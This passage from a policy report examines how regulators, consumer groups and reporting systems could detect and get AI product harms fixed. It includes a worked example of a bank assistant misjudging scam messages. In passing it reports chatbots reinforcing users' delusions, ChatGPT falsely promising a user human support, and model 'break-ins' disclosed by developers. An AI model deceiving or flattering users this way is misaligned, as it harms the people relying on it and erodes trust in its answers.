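The FTC can leave a complaint unanswered indefinitely, but in Britain certain consumer groups can require a reply. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, a government-designated group, such as Which? or Citizens Advice, can send the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a super-complaint, which must argue that some feature of a market is significantly harming consumers. The CMA then has 90 days to publish a response explaining what it will do, if anything, and why. Financial regulators have similar duties.

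Which? used this procedure in September 2016 on behalf of people whom criminals had tricked into making bank transfers. The Payment Systems Regulator replied that December. It declined to make banks cover the losses at that stage but got the industry to start collecting better statistics on these scams. Although the regulator replied quickly, compulsory refunds did not begin in Britain until October 2024, eight years after the super-complaint.

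Which? could use the same procedure for assistants like Ruth's. It could test several banks' assistants, send the transcripts to the Financial Conduct Authority along with cases from its helplines, and ask the regulator to respond. This would work best if many banks had the same problem. It would be too slow for a fault that lasts only days, like the one in OpenAI's April 2025 update.

The EU AI Act gives individuals a weaker right. Anyone with grounds to believe that a company has broken the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint into account in its work. The Act sets no deadline for an answer. Bad advice from a chatbot may not qualify, because the complaint must allege a breach of the Act, such as a company's failure to tell people that they are talking to a machine.

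Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a separate right to complain to the AI Office about the model's developer. If Ruth and her bank were in Ireland, the bank could probably use this right, but Ruth could not.

### The power to order changes

US consumer law gives the FTC two main grounds for ordering a company to change its behaviour. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. It is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

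The unfairness test can apply to an AI failure even if the company advertised nothing false. In 2023 the FTC accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using a facial recognition system that wrongly identified customers as shoplifters. The settlement barred Rite Aid from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years.

FTC orders can also help with detection. They typically require a company, often for years, to keep consumer complaints about the practice in question and hand them over on request. The agency would then see complaints that people sent only to the company.

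But the FTC has not used its powers consistently. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews, then cancelled it in December 2025, partly because the agency considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation. The FTC also generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, although it can seek penalties if the company later breaks an order.

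State attorneys general enforce similar laws and can often seek penalties straight away. In December 2025, a coalition of them wrote to AI companies about delusional outputs, asking them to publish timelines for detecting and responding to these outputs and to notify users who had seen them. The request resembled a duty to respond but had no legal force. Kentucky sued Character.AI in January 2026.

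The eight states that sued OpenAI in October filed in eight separate state courts. They allege that the company designed ChatGPT to win users' trust and then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping people plan attacks, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). OpenAI replied that it has industry-leading protections for young people and favours rules for the whole industry. The states want financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*, 2026). If they win, a court could order OpenAI to correct the kind of behaviour the Utah mother described in March 2025.

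Since April 2025, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority has no longer needed a court to rule that a company has broken consumer law. It can decide this itself, fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate customers. A shop whose chatbot wrongly told customers they had no right to a refund could be breaking that law, even if nobody at the shop intended to mislead them.

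EU authorities can order companies to withdraw or recall dangerous consumer products and can alert other member states. Manufacturers must report accidents in which their products cause death or serious harm to health. These rules would clearly cover an AI toy like the teddy bear, but it is less certain that they cover a chatbot on a website. The AI Act fills some of the gap. It bans AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways that cause significant harm. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to fine developers of general-purpose models and require them to restrict or withdraw a model.

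### Objections to these powers

Companies can reasonably complain that they can't know in advance what words like "unfair" and "serious" require of them. Ruth's loss of $6,200, for example, is a substantial injury, and checking with her bank didn't prevent it, but a court would also have to weigh the assistant's benefits to other customers. Precise definitions, however, can leave out important harms. California's law lists specific kinds of incident, yet no AI break-in has clearly met its definition. Broad laws are better suited to new kinds of failure, and agencies can make them more predictable by publishing examples.

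Another concern is duplicated paperwork, because from January 2027 a developer might have to report the same incident to three states and the EU, with different forms and deadlines. The burden should be small at first, since few incidents meet the states' definition. If lawmakers lower the thresholds to include ordinary harm, a common form will become much more important. Mumtaz and colleagues also recommend unified reporting across jurisdictions.

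The threat of punishment may also discourage companies from looking for problems or talking about them. Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed break-ins by their models, and both then received FTC demands about safety incidents. Other companies could conclude that it is safer to stay silent. GovAI suggests testing safe harbour arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. It also recommends mandatory reports of near misses, independent investigations of serious incidents and rules requiring developers to preserve specified data.

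The federal government seems to be moving towards limiting liability for companies that report their own incidents. In mid-November the White House task force advised agencies to limit liability for 12 months for companies that voluntarily report critical security incidents, according to *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news item from the software company Emergent. The FTC's chair helps lead the task force while his agency investigates two of the companies that could benefit. A sensible compromise would stop an agency from using a promptly filed report as evidence for a fine, but still let it order a fix and let injured people sue.

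Federal politicians have also tried to stop states from regulating AI, arguing that companies can't follow 50 sets of rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That December President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. On 30 November 2026 Fischer and Presta still described US reporting requirements as largely a matter of state law and expected the New York and Illinois laws to take effect on schedule.

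Companies can challenge state laws too. By early October 2026, a federal appeals court had paused Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images while xAI appealed, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Investigation Into OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies* (2026). General consumer law is harder to challenge as AI regulation because it applies to every business. The eight states are relying on it against OpenAI. Seven of them have Republican attorneys general, so a federal ban that also blocked such lawsuits would face opposition within the president's own party.

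### Which powers work for which harm

The table compares how useful each power would be against the three kinds of harm.

| Power | AI failure | AI-enabled fraud | Deceptive selling or design |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC demands and market studies | Strong: can obtain complaints, test results and usage figures | Limited: the developer may not know who misused its product | Strong: can obtain advertisements and internal tests |
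| Incident-reporting laws | Useful in the EU for deaths and serious injuries; weak for everyday harm | Weak: the product may have worked as designed | Weak: a false advertisement is not normally an incident |
| UK super-complaints | Useful when many companies' products have the same fault | Useful for gaps in protection by banks | Useful for practices that are common in a market |
| EU right to complain | Useful only if the failure involves a breach of the AI Act | Rarely useful | Useful against banned manipulation and undisclosed chatbots |
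| Orders and fines under consumer law | Can force a fix, but the agency must prove unfairness or deception | Can reach the scammer, but reaches the toolmaker only if it also broke the law | Strong: the laws were written for this |
| EU product safety rules | Strong for toys and devices; uncertain for chatbots | Little use | Useful only if the design makes a product dangerous |

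## Getting reports to developers and answers back

Most faults in AI products will never lead to an FTC demand or a lawsuit, so fixing them depends on agencies and companies routinely sharing what they know. An agency with 60 complaints about an assistant can't interpret them without conversation logs and usage figures. The company that runs the assistant has both, but it may not know that anyone has complained.

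### How developers take reports

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. The table shows the four that belong to large developers, as they were when the researchers checked them between July 2025 and January 2026.

| Form | Intended for | Required fields | Anonymous reports | Process for sharing reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, through HackerOne | Security flaws | 5 | Yes | Yes |
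| Google | Security flaws | 8 or 9 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI, through Bugcrowd | Security flaws | 4 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI's content form | Content that breaks its policies | 6 to 9 | No | No |

HackerOne and Bugcrowd manage security researchers' reports for other companies. Only OpenAI's content form would suit someone who had received dangerous medical advice from a chatbot, although Google has separate channels for content complaints.

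Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted didn't know that OpenAI and Anthropic had these forms, and ordinary customers are even less likely to know about them. Some people ask the chatbot for help instead, like the Pennsylvania subscriber to whom ChatGPT falsely promised human support.

Developers told the researchers that to fix a flaw they need to know the model, its version, how the user accessed it (for example, through another company's app) and the user's location, which can affect what the law requires. Most of the 12 systems ask only for the model's name or leave the rest to a free-text box. The FTC's and FBI's forms have the same weakness. The researchers also found little evidence that developers pass reports on to competitors whose models may have the same flaw.

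### What developers share about scams

Developers exchange more information about criminals. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network in Cambodia that used ChatGPT to invent dating profiles, translate messages to victims and forge documents. OpenAI began investigating after a tip from WhatsApp, then banned the accounts and sent details to other companies and the authorities.

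OpenAI doesn't name any bank, hotline or consumer agency as a source. It judged the harm from the scammers' own conversations, which suggested that they had targeted hundreds of people and that some had lost thousands of dollars, but it couldn't verify the losses. Victims' reports might have helped it do so. For example, if a scammer had typed a bank account number into ChatGPT, the FBI could have searched IC3's complaints for it and told OpenAI how much the victims had lost. OpenAI doesn't say whether any authority sent information back.

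Technology companies help each other. OpenAI and Meta have each shared information that led to further investigation, and OpenAI (2025) credits a report by Anthropic with helping it connect two influence operations. Such help matters because offenders may use several companies' models in one operation (OpenAI, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, 2026).

OpenAI also joined the Global Anti-Scam Alliance in December 2025, which gives it a part in the alliance's research and advisory board. The announcement does not mention receiving victims' reports. Microsoft has joined both the alliance and the Global Signal Exchange, through which companies share signs of fraud. Scam.org, a public service for checking and reporting scams, has also joined the exchange, so some victims' reports can now reach technology companies.

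These arrangements do little about AI failures. A company can pass on the address of a scam website without admitting fault, but if it tells competitors that its own chatbot gives dangerous advice, it risks bad publicity and lawsuits. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats, but these also differ from ordinary consumer harm. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 recommended a centre for sharing information about AI security threats. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues, in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, call the plan a positive first step but want a full system for reporting harm.

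### Aggregated individual reporting

Dai and colleagues propose aggregated individual reporting, a system that collects and combines reports about one named AI product. Its most unusual feature is that whoever runs it decides in advance what result will lead to action. For a product that makes loan decisions, the result could be strong statistical evidence that a lender refuses one group too often, and the action could be to prepare a discrimination case. For a hospital's note-writing tool, the result could be a cluster of similar medication errors.

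Setting a condition in advance makes it harder to explain away an inconvenient result, but a condition written for a known harm won't detect a new one. Dai and colleagues therefore also allow analysts to look for whatever trends emerge, without a preset condition, and then judge how serious they are.

The proposal does not require developers to fix anything. A developer that runs the system can keep the findings to itself, and an outsider that runs it may run out of money. For example, UberCheats, a browser extension for checking couriers' pay, no longer exists. Dai and colleagues also warn that people may file false or exaggerated reports to manipulate the result.

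### Flaw disclosure

In 2025, Longpre and other researchers proposed a standard form for reporting AI flaws, legal protection for people who report them, and a way to send each report to every affected developer. In 2026, they released FLARE-AI, a working version of the form and the delivery system.

The system first asks three yes-or-no questions: whether harm has already happened, whether someone could exploit the flaw maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If it does involve such material, the system blocks the report and directs the person to the proper authorities, because even sending the evidence could be a crime. Everyone else must complete six fields and can complete up to 30. One optional field is a session identifier, which lets the developer find the conversation in its logs.

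FLARE-AI then suggests recipients based on the model involved, and the person chooses which developers, security agencies and databases should get the report. This could save a lot of work when several companies' models have the same flaw.

FLARE-AI doesn't store reports by default. That protects privacy, but it means nobody would notice 60 similar reports unless a recipient counted them. The system doesn't format reports for regulators. Longpre and colleagues leave for future work the problem of flaws that spread from one company's model to another company's product. They improved the form with advice from 49 experts and trials in which security researchers reported real flaws. They have not yet shown that it gets flaws fixed faster, or that ordinary consumers can use it.

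Legal protection for testers has to come from developers or lawmakers. Many developers' terms of service prohibit safety research, so a tester could lose their account or face legal action. In March 2024 more than 350 researchers and advocates asked for a safe harbour, according to Bommasani and colleagues. Such protection matters more to a group that deliberately looks for faults, like Which?, than to a customer who comes across one.

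### Adverse event reporting

Gailmard and colleagues want the government to run a reporting system for AI like the ones it runs for medicines and aircraft. Developers would have to report a short list of severe events, while users and deployers could report anything else voluntarily. The government would send each report to the agency with expertise in that field, so a report about a faulty medical device would go to the Food and Drug Administration. Companies that reported promptly and openly would get some protection from punishment, unless they had been wilfully negligent.

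The evidence comes from 21 studies of American reporting systems and a comparison of 11 such systems. One model is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA runs for the aviation regulator. Pilots can admit mistakes to it in confidence and get some immunity from penalties.

The California frontier policy report by Bommasani and colleagues recommends much the same combination of compulsory and voluntary reports. Gailmard, Spence and their co-author Daniel Ho also worked on it, so it isn't independent support. It adds that agencies could share anonymised findings with other developers. It also suggests exempting developers from compulsory reporting if they test a product sufficiently before release and publish a summary. This exemption would be a mistake, because the reporting system exists to catch what those tests miss. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update, for example, had done well in most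 of its tests.

A short list of severe events would keep the number of reports manageable, but it would probably leave out Ruth's $6,200. Such a list is also hard to write for general-purpose AI, whose harms can vary widely between settings, as *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) points out. Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge the need for usage figures but don't solve that problem.

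| | Aggregated individual reporting | Flaw disclosure | Adverse event reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who runs it | The developer, an organisation that uses the product, or an outsider | Researchers built the form; each recipient handles its own reports | Government |
| Who reports | Anyone the product affects | Mainly researchers, though anyone can | Developers must report severe events; others may report |
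| What leads to action | A pattern that meets a condition set in advance | Any single report | A severe event or a pattern |
| Main gaps | No duty on the developer to act; uncertain funding | No counting across reports; little help when two companies share a fault | Everyday harm, at least initially; usage figures |

### Sixty reports about one assistant

Suppose a fraud hotline receives 60 reports from customers of Ruth's bank that the bank's assistant told them a scam message was genuine. The bank wrote the assistant's instructions, and a developer supplies the model to this bank and several others.

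The hotline asks each caller for the time of the conversation, the conversation number on the screen, the text of the scam message, and permission to pass these on. Six of the conversations took place in May and 54 in June.

Reports rose ninefold between May and June, but more people may have been using the assistant. The bank finds that customers asked the assistant about suspicious messages in 80,000 conversations in May and 90,000 in June. The rate of reports therefore rose eightfold, from 0.75 to 6 per 10,000 conversations. A news story about the hotline could still explain the rise.

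The bank checks the conversation numbers against its logs, which removes duplicates and invented reports. All 60 reports are real. Its staff then read 1,000 randomly chosen conversations from May and 1,000 from June. The assistant called a scam message genuine in two of the May conversations and 30 of the June ones. Publicity can't explain this difference, because the sample didn't depend on who had complained.

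The June sample implies about 2,700 wrong answers that month (between 1,900 and 3,800, allowing for sampling error), or roughly 50 for every report the hotline received. The bank can now search its logs for the other affected customers and warn them, perhaps before some have sent money.

The bank changed the assistant's instructions on 30 May, and the developer released a new version of the model on 1 June. To find out which change caused the failure, the two companies take 40 of the reported scam messages and give each one to the assistant 25 times under every combination of the old and new models and instructions. The table shows how often the assistant calls the messages genuine.

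| | Bank's old instructions | Bank's new instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 2% |
| New model | 3% | 40% |

These messages had already fooled the assistant, so 40 percent is much higher than the rate in ordinary conversations. More importantly, neither change does much harm without the other. If the bank had tested its new instructions on the old model, and the developer had tested its new model without the bank's instructions, both could honestly have reported that nothing was wrong.

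The bank can restore its old instructions the same day, which reduces the error rate on these messages to 3 percent. The developer then has to correct the model, because another bank could write similar instructions.

The companies tell the hotline which dates and versions were affected, how many customers received wrong answers, and when they fixed the fault. The hotline passes this on to its callers and checks whether the reports stop.

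A reasonable timetable would look like this:

| Deadline | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Hotline | Sends the conversation numbers and times to the bank, and a summary to the bank's regulator |
| Day 2 | Bank | Confirms receipt, stops the deletion of relevant logs and alerts the developer |
| Day 7 | Bank | Reports the usage figures and the results of its sample |
| Day 10 | Bank and developer | Finish testing the combinations |
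| Day 15 | Bank and developer | Fix the fault, or explain in writing why they haven't |
| Day 45 | Hotline | Checks for new reports and asks for a repeat of the test |

Banks already have 15 days to answer a complaint that the CFPB forwards to them, so the main deadline is realistic. A bank shouldn't wait until the deadline if customers are losing money.

### Who could block the fix

The bank could stop the process on the first day, because it has no duty to respond to a hotline. If the callers also complained to the CFPB, the bank would have to respond, but it could send 60 separate explanations without looking for a common cause. The bank's regulator could demand the records if someone there recognised the problem.

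The developer could refuse to help because its contract is with the bank. It might also have withdrawn the old model, which would make half of the comparison impossible. Some business contracts require a developer to delete conversations quickly or not keep them at all, so the bank may have the only copy. If the bank has deleted its logs too, the callers' screenshots are the only remaining record.

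Lawyers at either company may advise against writing anything down, because the FTC could use an admission that 2,700 customers received wrong answers, and so could the customers. A safe harbour for prompt reports would ease the worry about the FTC.

### Private conversations and trade secrets

The hotline in this example never has to read a full conversation. It passes a number to the bank, which looks up its own records and returns only totals. When text has to leave the bank, software can remove names and account details first. FLARE-AI's design replaces the reporter's identity with a code, scans free text for personal information and gives public databases less detail than it gives developers. Such scans can miss an unusual life story that identifies someone without naming them.

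This reply is weaker when a relative makes the report, and none of the three proposals solves this problem. The mother in Utah couldn't give permission for anyone to read her son's conversations. OpenAI could have reviewed his account without telling her what it found, but an agency would then have had to take the company's word for the result.

Companies may also regard usage figures as trade secrets. The hotline doesn't need the totals, only the percentage change in conversations between May and June, which was a rise of 12.5 percent. Dividing the ninefold rise in reports by 1.125 gives the same eightfold increase. Bommasani and colleagues add that companies lose little by publishing what their competitors already know, and can share more sensitive information confidentially with a government that has good security. An investigator tracing a fault like this one would rarely need the most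 valuable secrets, such as how the developer trained the model.

### Models that nobody can log

If the bank ran its own copy of an open-weight model, which anyone can download, the developer would have no logs, but the bank might. An outside tester could also download the same version and repeat the test without the developer's permission, which makes open-weight models easier to investigate in this respect than closed ones.

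Models that run on private computers are the hardest case. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the websites that host these models publish the number of downloads, and that services that run them for customers publish the number of queries or users. The number of queries would be a fairer measure of use than the number of downloads, since one downloaded copy might serve a million people and another might never run. If a criminal clones voices on a laptop, there may be no log that an investigator can obtain. No reporting system adequately solves this problem, although banks and phone companies can still act against the fraud.

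### Agencies without technical staff

Agencies can borrow expertise. After the Morris worm disrupted the internet in 1988, the US Defense Department's research agency and Carnegie Mellon University set up a centre that still coordinates the repair of software flaws. In medicine, academics and regulators set up a project called RADAR in 1998, which found unknown dangers of cancer drugs and anticoagulants and led to changes in their labels. Gailmard and colleagues report that RADAR found problems faster than the Food and Drug Administration did alone, although RADAR's own researchers made that comparison.

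A university could run the tests on the bank's assistant in the same way, but it would still need money. An agency would still need staff who could understand the results, and it would have to be willing to use its powers to act on them. Stanford HAI's policy brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that reporting systems don't necessarily require massive new spending. But Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that administering compulsory reports of cyber incidents would cost billions of dollars over ten years, while the US government's AI safety institute had a budget of $10 million in 2024. A narrow pilot would cost far less than a national system.

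### Companies that supply the data

Companies can influence a reporting system's findings without lying. If the bank counted messages instead of conversations in June, and customers sent five messages per conversation, its figure would rise from 90,000 to 450,000, and the rate of reports would appear to have risen by only 60 percent since May. An agency could prevent this by defining the units itself and having an auditor check them.

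Developers also help build the reporting systems. Nine of the 49 experts who advised on FLARE-AI worked for AI developers. Including them makes sense because developers have to use the reports, but it also gives them influence over the form's questions. Scam.org uses OpenAI's technology, according to a partner company quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Scamnetic Joins Global Anti Scam Alliance as a Founding Cybersecurity Partner*. If Scam.org's assistant wrongly told someone that a scam was legitimate, that person would need a way to complain to somebody other than Scam.org or OpenAI.

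The best protection is to keep some of the evidence outside the companies' control. The hotline has its own reports, and it could test the assistant as a consumer group would. If the assistant kept approving scams while the bank's figures showed no problem, the hotline would have good reason to distrust the figures. Testing works for faults that outsiders can reproduce. When a failure is rare, or depends on what a chatbot remembers about one person, only someone with access to the logs can check the company's account, and an agency may need a legal order to get the logs.
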